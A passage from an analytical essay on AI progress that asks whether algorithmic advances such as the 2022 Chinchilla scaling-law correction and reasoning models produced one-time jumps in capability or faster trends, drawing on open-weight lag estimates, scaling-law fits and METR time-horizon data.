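Progress is smoother if rival labs learn parts of the method before it is complete. Suppose the tenfold gain is the product of three parts, worth 2-fold, 2-fold and 2.5-fold, and researchers publish each part when they find it. One lab releases a model with the first part in February, another releases one with the first two in May, and the imagined lab adds the last part in October. These releases advance the frontier by 2.8, 2.8 and 3.7 months of progress, so the whole gain doesn't arrive in a single release.

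Sharing a method makes progress more gradual only if its parts are useful separately. If a method has three parts and the first two do nothing without the third, labs can discuss those two openly for years, and the most capable models won't improve from them until somebody has all three. Publication can make the jump happen sooner by increasing the number of people who might find the missing part, but it doesn't make the jump smaller.

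### When nobody copies the method

If the method stays secret, the lab that found it keeps its lead until rivals discover it themselves. If that lab uses its new model only internally, the best public models will show no jump in capability, even though the lab has already made one.

A secret method also improves only the finder's share of the world's compute. Suppose the finder has a quarter of the compute at all the frontier labs. If it alone uses the method, the labs' total effective compute rises 3.25-fold (0.75 + 0.25 × 10), which is equivalent to less than five months of progress. If every lab uses it, the total rises tenfold. Fast copying therefore increases the effects that depend on how much work AI does, rather than on how good the best model is.

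Secrecy across the whole industry would slow the ordinary trend too. In the worked case, software improves fourfold a year. If half of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from other labs' ideas, a lab without access to them improves its software only twofold a year, and its effective compute grows tenfold a year instead of 20-fold. The new method then equals 12 months of ordinary progress instead of 9, a larger jump relative to the trend.

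### How quickly do labs catch up?

The best-known case of fast copying began with OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, according to *How far behind are open models?*, and the full version on 5 December. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full version. An article listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

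OpenAI had not published its training method for o1, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. But rivals could learn from the announcement that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked and kept working with more compute, which may have been the most useful thing to know. DeepSeek then published its own method, which made the next lab's job easier.

The four months between o1-preview and R1 probably understate how far behind DeepSeek was, because they leave out the time between OpenAI's prototype and the preview. OpenAI had also announced o3 a month before R1 came out and matched o1. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, still scored slightly below o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although the difference was well within the margin of error. According to SemiAnalysis, catching up took longer in the previous generation, when DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o seven months after GPT-4o's release.

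More recent estimates come from tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI tracks their general ability, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test individual models.

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Lag behind the frontier | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
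| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

How far a rival lab trails the frontier depends a lot on the test. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been at the frontier only weeks before. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the same model significantly below the newest frontier systems at hacking.

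Epoch AI says its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* measures how many months after a closed model first reached a given score an open one did. It leaves out scores that no open model has reached yet, which may turn out to be the ones that took longest to match.

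### Measuring a lag after a jump

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure how far a follower is behind. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the present frontier. Published lags are usually backward-looking, because forward-looking ones require a forecast.

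After a jump, the backward-looking gap can badly understate how far behind a rival is. Three months after the imagined lab's release, a rival that hasn't copied the method has made three months of ordinary progress. The frontier passed the rival's current level on the day of the release, so the backward-looking gap is three months, but the rival is nine months of ordinary progress behind.

The mismatch is milder in Epoch AI's data. Open models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, but the average difference in score was 8 points, about what OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the test is lenient, counting an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of resampled scores. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

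### Copying the model instead of the method

A follower can also catch up by distillation, training its own model on another model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example cited in Epoch AI's newsletter, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated while using 3% of the training compute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent AI progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

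Some compute figures are consistent with distillation playing a large role. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Software progress that cuts the compute needed fourfold a year would only halve it in that time. Distillation could explain much of the remaining difference of about sixfold, but so could better methods or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

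If the imagined lab's rival distils the new model, it gains some of the model's ability without the algorithm behind it. This closes much of the gap, but the rival's next large training run is no more efficient than before. The rival also can't start distilling until it has access to the new model. Distillation can therefore shorten a public lead, but it can't make the earlier jump in frontier capability more gradual.

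This makes the lag figures a poor measure of how fast methods spread, because they also reflect differences in compute. In the worked case, a follower that knew every method the leader knew, but had a tenth of its training compute, would trail it by nine months.

### Labs are sharing less

The leading American companies publish fewer details than they used to. Epoch AI labels its estimate of training compute confident for GPT-3, likely for GPT-4 and speculative for GPT-5, and it has no estimate for o1 or o3. This is indirect evidence of secrecy about methods, because the estimates concern compute. Anthropic also had METR leave evidence out of a public report because publishing it might speed up other developers.

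Chinese companies still publish a lot of their research, including Moonshot's work on Muon and DeepSeek's reasoning recipe. Their methods can reach every lab within weeks, while methods found at OpenAI or Anthropic spread through leaks, departing staff and rediscovery.

Companies can hide how they built a model more easily than what it does, and it isn't clear that their secrecy has slowed followers much. Epoch AI's estimate of the followers' average lag rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, but UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7.

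### Does competition make jumps rare?

Competition might also prevent a large step from happening, as Christiano argued in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. Making an invention valuable usually takes a lot of work, and when the rewards are large, many people do that work. He thought a fourfold improvement in a year was quite possible on a neglected problem, but that improvements that large become steadily less likely as more people and money arrive. He agreed that his view depends on the most powerful AI coming out of the heavily funded mainstream.

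Yudkowsky's side objected that nobody can price in an insight before someone has it. Even a perfectly efficient market would not reflect an undiscovered fact of physics, such as how easy it is to build a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky also doubted that research scales with money, since core research teams often stop benefiting from more people once they reach about 50.

One test case in the debate was EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play. It seemed to be a large advance over DeepMind's MuZero, and Yudkowsky at first thought it refuted Christiano's view. An outside estimate then put the gain at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, so this one was close to the trend. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky conceded the point, but said that progress with occasional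 jumps also looks smooth most of the time. In support of his side, DeepMind had reportedly tried the central idea earlier for another purpose, seen no benefit, and neglected it for a while.

Christiano's argument depends on enough people exploring related ideas that some of them find a partial version of the method first, or find the whole thing while models are still small. Investors don't have to foresee the idea for this to happen, so the argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's correct point that money can't buy an idea nobody has had. But if a method works only when complete and gives the same tenfold gain at every scale, more competitors would bring the discovery forward without making the jump any smaller.

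It is also hard to say which field has to be crowded. One reader of the debate observed that many people were working on flight when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but mostly on balloons and airships. After any surprise, someone can define the field so narrowly that nobody was working in it. Christiano replied that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones, and that in a large field people invest in them well before they overtake. This reply is weakest for a method that starts to outperform older ones only near frontier scale, where the field is never crowded.

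## Was the 2022 change in scaling laws a one-time gain?

The imagined lab's method may give a one-time gain of nine months, or it may also speed up later progress, so that the gap from the old trend keeps growing. The 2022 correction to the scaling laws for language models is a good case for telling these outcomes apart, because it was large, its date is known, and anyone can roughly calculate how much it helped.

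### Parallel lines and diverging lines

On a graph of the logarithm of effective compute against time, steady growth is a straight line whose slope is the pace of progress. A level shift by a factor of m raises the line by log m without changing its slope, so the lab stays the same number of months ahead of the old line for as long as the old pace lasts. A growth-rate change alters the slope. It makes almost no difference at first, but the gap from the old line widens every year.

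Suppose a lab's effective compute grows 10-fold a year. One discovery would multiply its effective compute by 10, once. Another would permanently raise its growth to 20-fold a year. After t years, the lab would have 10 × 10ᵗ times its original effective compute with the first discovery and 20ᵗ times with the second. These are equal when 2ᵗ = 10, after about 3.3 years. The table gives the lab's lead over its old trend, in months of progress at the old pace.

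| Years after the discovery | Lead from a one-time 10-fold gain | Lead from a rise in pace to 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | none |
| 1 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 3.3 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 36 months |

A year or two of data often can't distinguish a one-time gain from a lasting increase in the pace of progress. If a lab gradually adopts a method with a tenfold gain over a year, its effective compute grows 100-fold that year instead of the usual 10-fold. An observer would reasonably suspect that the pace had increased, since growth returns to 10-fold only in the following year.

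Economists have seen this pattern with older technologies, such as the light bulb (Baily, Byrne and colleagues 2025, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*). Better lighting made work safer and easier, so output per hour grew faster while employers were installing bulbs. Once nearly every workplace had them, output per hour stayed higher but went back to growing at its old rate. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept prompting other inventions. Factories first replaced their belts with wires and motors, and then found they could lay out production more flexibly. The paper's third example is the compound microscope, which raised growth by making research itself more productive.

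Baily and colleagues describe the dynamo's effect as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. A lasting rise in the pace of AI progress could likewise consist of many one-time gains, if one insight makes the next ones easier to find. Whether the 2022 gain was a light bulb or a dynamo therefore depends on what came after it, not on its size.

### A bigger model or more text?

A lab with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on a lot. The compute it needs is roughly

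C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. Doubling the model therefore means halving the text.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gave the first influential advice on how to divide training compute between model size and amount of text. Based on experiments with Transformers of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, it concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. Under this rule, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text.

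Over the next two years the largest models grew about as this advice would suggest. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

In March 2022 a DeepMind team disagreed. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported on more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted the results with the formula

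L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the floor on the loss. The second term is the error due to the model's finite size, and the third is the error due to the finite amount of training text. With training compute C fixed, a larger model shrinks the second term but raises the third, so the loss is lowest where the two effects cancel. The fit gave an α of about 0.34 and a β of about 0.28, so the best N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), or 0.46. Two other ways of analysing the runs gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.50. Model size and the amount of text should therefore grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter near the scale of Gopher.

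The team calculated that the best model they could train with the compute used for Gopher would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test this, they trained a model at the top of that range, called Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
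| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Rebalancing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer, a slightly different mix of text and a modified way of splitting text into tokens. Because it read more than four times as much text as Gopher, it was more likely to have seen some test material during training, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on tests such as MMLU than on pure text prediction. The comparison also uses only two large runs. Still, Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse on four, which would be hard to achieve by changing the optimizer.

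### How the older law went wrong

Hoffmann's team attributed the discrepancy to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Labs usually lower it towards the end of a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule regardless of a run's length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced the older procedure, including its mistakes, then made one correction at a time and measured how the exponent relating the best model size to compute changed.

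| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 procedure | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate's decline to the run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decline | 0.50 |

The starting figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had already roughly corrected a raw exponent of 0.88 for one of these problems. Hoffmann's team had suspected the learning rate's decline, but it made little difference, and the exponent in the last row is 0.50 without it.

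The other three errors all distorted the results for small models most. Kaplan's team left out the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every word that might come next. This omission understates compute by about 10% for the larger models Porian and colleagues trained and about 90% for the smallest.

Each run also began with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which could be longer than the ideal run for a small model. Small models had to train on extra text to get past it, so the best amount of text appeared to grow very slowly with compute. Finally, every model trained in batches of about half a million tokens, so the small ones got only a few hundred parameter updates.

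Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Kaplan's team had left embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each word, out of its parameter counts. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but about half of a model with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's fitted formula, counted parameters Kaplan's way over Kaplan's range of model sizes, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

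Most of Kaplan's runs used models much smaller than GPT-3, many of them more than a thousand times smaller. The older law described these small models fairly well and went wrong only when labs applied it to models far larger than those in the experiments.

### What the correction was worth

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain by assuming that Hoffmann's formula was correct. They calculated the loss of a model with the size and amount of training text that Kaplan's team would have recommended, then the compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Gundlach team's figure for 2023, the balanced model needs 3.7 times less compute.

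The same formula gives the gain at other scales. The table converts the gain to months using the growth rates that the team quotes for the period, which are 4.1-fold a year from training compute and 2.83-fold from better methods, or 11.6-fold a year combined.

| Training compute | Gain from rebalancing | Worth at the pace of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0-fold | nothing |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2-fold | 1 month |
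| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8-fold | 3 months |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7-fold | 6 months |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 11-fold | 12 months |

So rebalancing is an unusual scale-dependent method. The two laws agree almost exactly in the region where Kaplan's team ran its experiments, and the gain from following the newer law grows as models move beyond that region. The gain stays below 10-fold over much of the range that developers have used, but Forethought interprets the same calculation as showing a gain of 10-fold or more at the frontier.

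*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated smaller gains of 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and 4-fold at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For PaLM, the formula from Gundlach's team would give about 25-fold. The estimates differ partly because the earlier study compared the losses that the two laws predict, while Gundlach's team applied Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's formula.

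The largest figures probably overstate what labs gained, because no lab seems to have followed the older recipe that far. With GPT-3's compute, that recipe calls for a model of about 500 billion parameters trained on only 100 billion tokens of text. GPT-3 was about a third of that size and was trained on three times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that, because of hardware limits, researchers tend to train smaller models for longer than is most efficient. Hoffmann's formula, applied to the models' actual sizes, gives a gain from rebalancing of 2.5- to 3-fold for GPT-3, 3- to 4-fold for Gopher and 5- to 6-fold for MT-NLG. These gains equal four to nine months of progress at the pace of the time, so the six-month figure is about right for labs like these.

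Some labs may have gained less from the change. Gundlach and colleagues warn that for many models it is unclear how the developers balanced parameters and training data. A lab that had found a better balance before 2022 without publishing it would have gained nothing from the paper. The evidence that the old practice was common comes from developers who published their numbers. PaLM, for example, used 1.44 tokens per parameter, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes as close to Kaplan's recommendation.

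Even so, the gain was strikingly small. The correction overturned the rule of thumb behind several of the world's largest models, but it was worth less than the imagined lab's nine months.

### Did the correction also change the pace?

The 2022 change may not have been purely a one-time gain, because the penalty for using the older recipe keeps growing. In the formula from Gundlach's team, the penalty at large scale grows roughly as the square root of compute. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a lab that kept the older recipe would have lost another factor of two every year. A lab that switched in 2022 would have a widening lead over it, so relative to that lab, the switch looks like a change in growth rate.

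Nobody would have kept to the older recipe for long, though. By Hoffmann's formula, making Gopher infinitely large while still training it on 300 billion tokens would have removed less than a fifth of its avoidable loss, because the rest came from a shortage of text. Labs that kept enlarging their models would soon have found that the extra spending improved them very little, and more researchers would have looked for the cause.

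The more natural comparison is with a hypothetical lab that had balanced its models correctly from the start. Its effective compute would have grown at the full rate that its spending and other research allowed. Real labs caught up with it in 2022 and then progressed at the same pace. Seen this way, the correction was a one-time gain that also ended a slowdown. Anyone who fits a trend line to the years just before 2022 may therefore find that progress sped up afterwards, even if rebalancing made no later discovery easier.

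### Is there a step in 2022?

Scores on one benchmark, MMLU, seem to show a sudden jump. According to *Language models surprised us*, skilled forecasters predicted in mid-2021 that the best score would rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022. The actual best score was Chinchilla's 68%, which also exceeded the 63% they had predicted for June 2023.

Yet Gopher, with its poor balance, had already passed the 2022 forecast with 60%. It scored 16 points above GPT-3 about a year and a half later. At that pace, Chinchilla's further 7.6 points would have taken eight or nine months. This agrees only roughly with the six-month estimate, because a trend based on two models is unreliable. The forecasters were further off on MATH, a set of competition problems, where they expected 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. That result came from Minerva, a model with the old balance that Google built by training PaLM further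 on mathematical text.

Broader measures can't settle this question. Epoch AI extended its capabilities index back to December 2021 but urges caution about values from before 2023. The index was then rising by about 8 points a year, so a jump equal to six months of progress would be 4 points. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of about three to five points even for leading models from late 2024 and early 2025, and the older scores are less certain. Another Epoch AI analysis has data starting only in March 2022, the month the Chinchilla paper appeared, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. The only clear break Epoch AI found in the index was in April 2024.

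The gain was probably also spread out. A lab that had just trained a large model the old way wouldn't retrain it, so it would change the balance between model size and training data in its next big run, perhaps a year later. If labs switched at different times over 12 to 18 months, a gain worth six months of progress would raise the pace by a third to a half during that period, and then the pace would return to normal. A temporary speedup of that size is easy to miss on a noisy graph.

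### Why nobody can do it twice

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. At the best balance, the benefit of a slightly larger model equals the harm from less text, so small changes make almost no difference. With the constants that Hoffmann's team fitted, a model half the ideal size, trained on twice the text, needs only about 16% more compute to reach the same loss as an ideally balanced model. A lab that misjudges the best size by a factor of two therefore loses little and would gain little from a more accurate estimate. Only a lab very far from the optimum, as the builders of Gopher and MT-NLG were, could improve its compute efficiency several-fold by moving to it.

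The best model size for a given compute budget is still somewhat uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by researchers at Epoch AI, reconstructed part of the original data and disputed the narrow confidence intervals of the first fit. Pearce and Song calculate that, with the replication's constants, the best size grows as training compute to the power 0.51 instead of 0.46, a small correction compared with the earlier drop from 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best size grows more slowly at high budgets. If so, the models they recommended were still slightly too big.

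The best argument for calling the correction a dynamo is that it sent labs looking for more and better text. Hoffmann's team argued for such a search in 2022, and in Patel and Han's experiments, better data accounted for the larger part of six years of public progress. But labs were already improving their data before 2022, and nobody has measured how much of the later work would have happened anyway. Such side effects are also common. Baily and colleagues note that even the light bulb had one, because demand for lighting led to central power stations.

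Labs have since deliberately moved away from the 2022 optimum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing the loss at a fixed training budget. A lab pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, and smaller models cost less to run. Developers therefore train many models on far more text than the rule calls for. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) traces this approach to Touvron and colleagues, who built Meta's Llama models to perform as well as possible within a given running budget.

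For the imagined lab, a model of half the ideal size would cost about half as much to run. It would need 16% more training compute, which at 20-fold growth a year is worth less than three weeks of progress, so a lab with many customers would accept the trade. The choice is harder at a quarter of the ideal size, because the lab needs about 1.8 times the compute, or more than two months of progress.

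These estimates may be too low for the most extreme cases. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) trained small models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that they kept improving. With enough text, they could match larger models trained with the usual balance. But the experiments also suggest that Hoffmann's way of fitting the formula exaggerates how much extra text helps a model that has already been trained on a great deal.

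## Did reasoning models raise the level of capability or the pace of progress?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The method behind it is probably the largest publicly known advance in AI algorithms since the Transformer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates its efficiency multiplier at roughly 10, the same as that of the imagined lab's method. The pace of progress roughly doubled and has stayed high for two years. A purely one-time gain of that size would have moved the frontier forward by about a year at the earlier pace, without changing the pace itself.

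### How reasoning models work

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Older models could do this if a user asked. The new part was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of thought. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In the simplest version, each attempt changes the model's parameters in proportion to

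(R − b) × ∇ log p

where R is the attempt's reward, b is the average reward on that problem, and ∇ log p is the direction of change that makes the attempt more probable. If 2 of the 16 attempts succeed, b is 0.125, so each success has a weight of 0.875 and each failure a weight of −0.125. If none succeeds, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The useful problems are those the model solves some of the time, and harder problems become useful as it improves. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, so a lab can continue for as long as it has suitable problems and compute.

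The other source of improvement is letting the finished model think for longer. The charts OpenAI published when it announced o1 showed that using 100 times as much compute for thinking raised the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from roughly 20% to 80%. Accuracy rose about half as much with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, so the same improvement would take roughly 10,000 times as much of it. But the lab pays for training only once, while it pays for thinking every time someone asks a question.

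To estimate the multiplier, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. It then calculated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used. About half of o1's gain came from training and half from longer thinking, which would make each worth about a threefold increase in compute. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a multiplier anywhere from 1 to 100.

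These multipliers are harder to interpret than those from pretraining experiments. Extended thinking made the newer Claude model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use. The gain also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit from o1-preview in personal writing and text editing.

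### A small stage that could grow quickly

OpenAI had a prototype reasoning model by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview. It released o3 only seven months after o1-preview, in April 2025.

Labs could scale up the new stage of training quickly because it used little compute at first. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last step |
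|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds almost nothing to a lab's total training compute, and the second less than doubles it. The third would take a lab more than a year if its total training compute grew fivefold a year. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 was probably one of the first two, if it refers to reinforcement learning. By July 2025, xAI appeared to have used nearly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining.

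We can look for this pattern in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's scores, shows how far later models were ahead of the trend before April 2024, when the best score rose by about 8 points a year. The result depends on where we start the trend line, so the table gives one version starting from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and another starting from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model before o1-preview.

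| Model | Release | Index score | Lead over a trend from GPT-4 Turbo | Lead over a trend from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136 | 9 months | 3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 14 months | 8 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 17 months | 11 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 18 months | 12 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 21 months | 15 months |

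Reasoning models brought something like a step in capability, which put them 8 to 14 months ahead of the old pace by the end of 2024. The step came in at least two parts, and its size is uncertain because the interval around o1-mini's score alone covers seven points, or almost a year of progress at the old pace. The lead then grew by another six or seven months over the next 11 months. Effective compute was growing about eightfold a year before April 2024, according to the earlier estimate. At that rate, a lead of 15 to 21 months corresponds to a gain of roughly 13- to 37-fold, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the early reasoning models.

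Ryan Greenblatt thinks the shift was very continuous, partly because a prototype existed long before o1. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on chains of thought probably produced the largest single jump in AI performance of the last few years.

Some benchmarks support Forethought's view. On problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, OpenAI put GPT-4o in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1-preview in the 62nd. But progress on GPQA Diamond looks more gradual in Epoch AI's data, where GPT-4o scored 49%, o1-preview 50%, o1-mini 60% and, ten months later, Grok 4 87%. OpenAI reported a much higher score for o1-preview, so the size of the gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview on this test depends on whose results we use.

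These views are more compatible than they sound. Performance on contest programming jumped in one day, but the index moved much less because it averages over many skills, some of which hardly improved.

### METR's time horizons

The other widely used evidence is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which we can write as

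P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That doesn't mean it worked alone for that long, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so we can describe their pace by how long they take to double.

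| Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | Greenblatt |
| 2024 | about 185 days | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | Greenblatt |
| Since 2024, older tasks | 109 days | METR |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | METR |
| November 2026 report | about 110 days (3.6 months) | Kinniment and colleagues |

The first three figures are from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). The next two are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the set of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper without any change in the models. The last figure is from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used harder tasks and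 found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

Greenblatt had thought labs might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 by greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. That would have been 1.8 doublings beyond GPT-5, or about a year ahead at the long-run pace. Instead, he found progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, and there were no very large jumps despite big increases in reinforcement learning.

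Single releases can still look like jumps. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. With a doubling time of 109 days, it would have been about eight. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tasks had become too easy to measure it well, so this is weak evidence of a jump.

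The estimated pace of progress is more reliable than the estimated time horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error of plausible size could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

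Equal ratios of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so they had probably left the 2-to-30-minute range not long before. This could exaggerate the speedup around 2024, but it can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly once they were measured in hours.

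### A jump, a bend, or both?

Epoch AI tested the question directly in April 2026, using four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it compared eight types of curve, including a single straight line, two separate lines and accelerating curves. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

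For the first three measures, the best overall choice was one line for reasoning models and another for other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the data show both a jump in capability and faster progress. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI's test doesn't rule out a gradual speedup without a jump.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no tools, and labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and labs have tried hardest to improve. They may agree partly because they share this bias, so together they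 are weaker evidence that AI sped up in general than three independent measures would be.

### What else could have bent the trend?

Some estimates date the change in trend to before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, which makes it harder to attribute the change to reasoning models. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fitted two connected lines to METR's data many times, each time leaving out a fifth of the models. The median estimate for the break was late April 2024, over four months before o1-preview. Epoch AI also puts the break in its own index in April 2024, but it puts the break in METR's time horizons in October, after o1-preview.

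Reinforcement learning may have started helping before chains of thought became long. One commenter on the post noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was so good at software engineering that people suspected Anthropic had used it. If so, a rough version of the method reached users early, which is one way a delay can shrink a jump. The exact date of the break is also uncertain, because a few strong models released just before o1-preview can make the break appear earlier.

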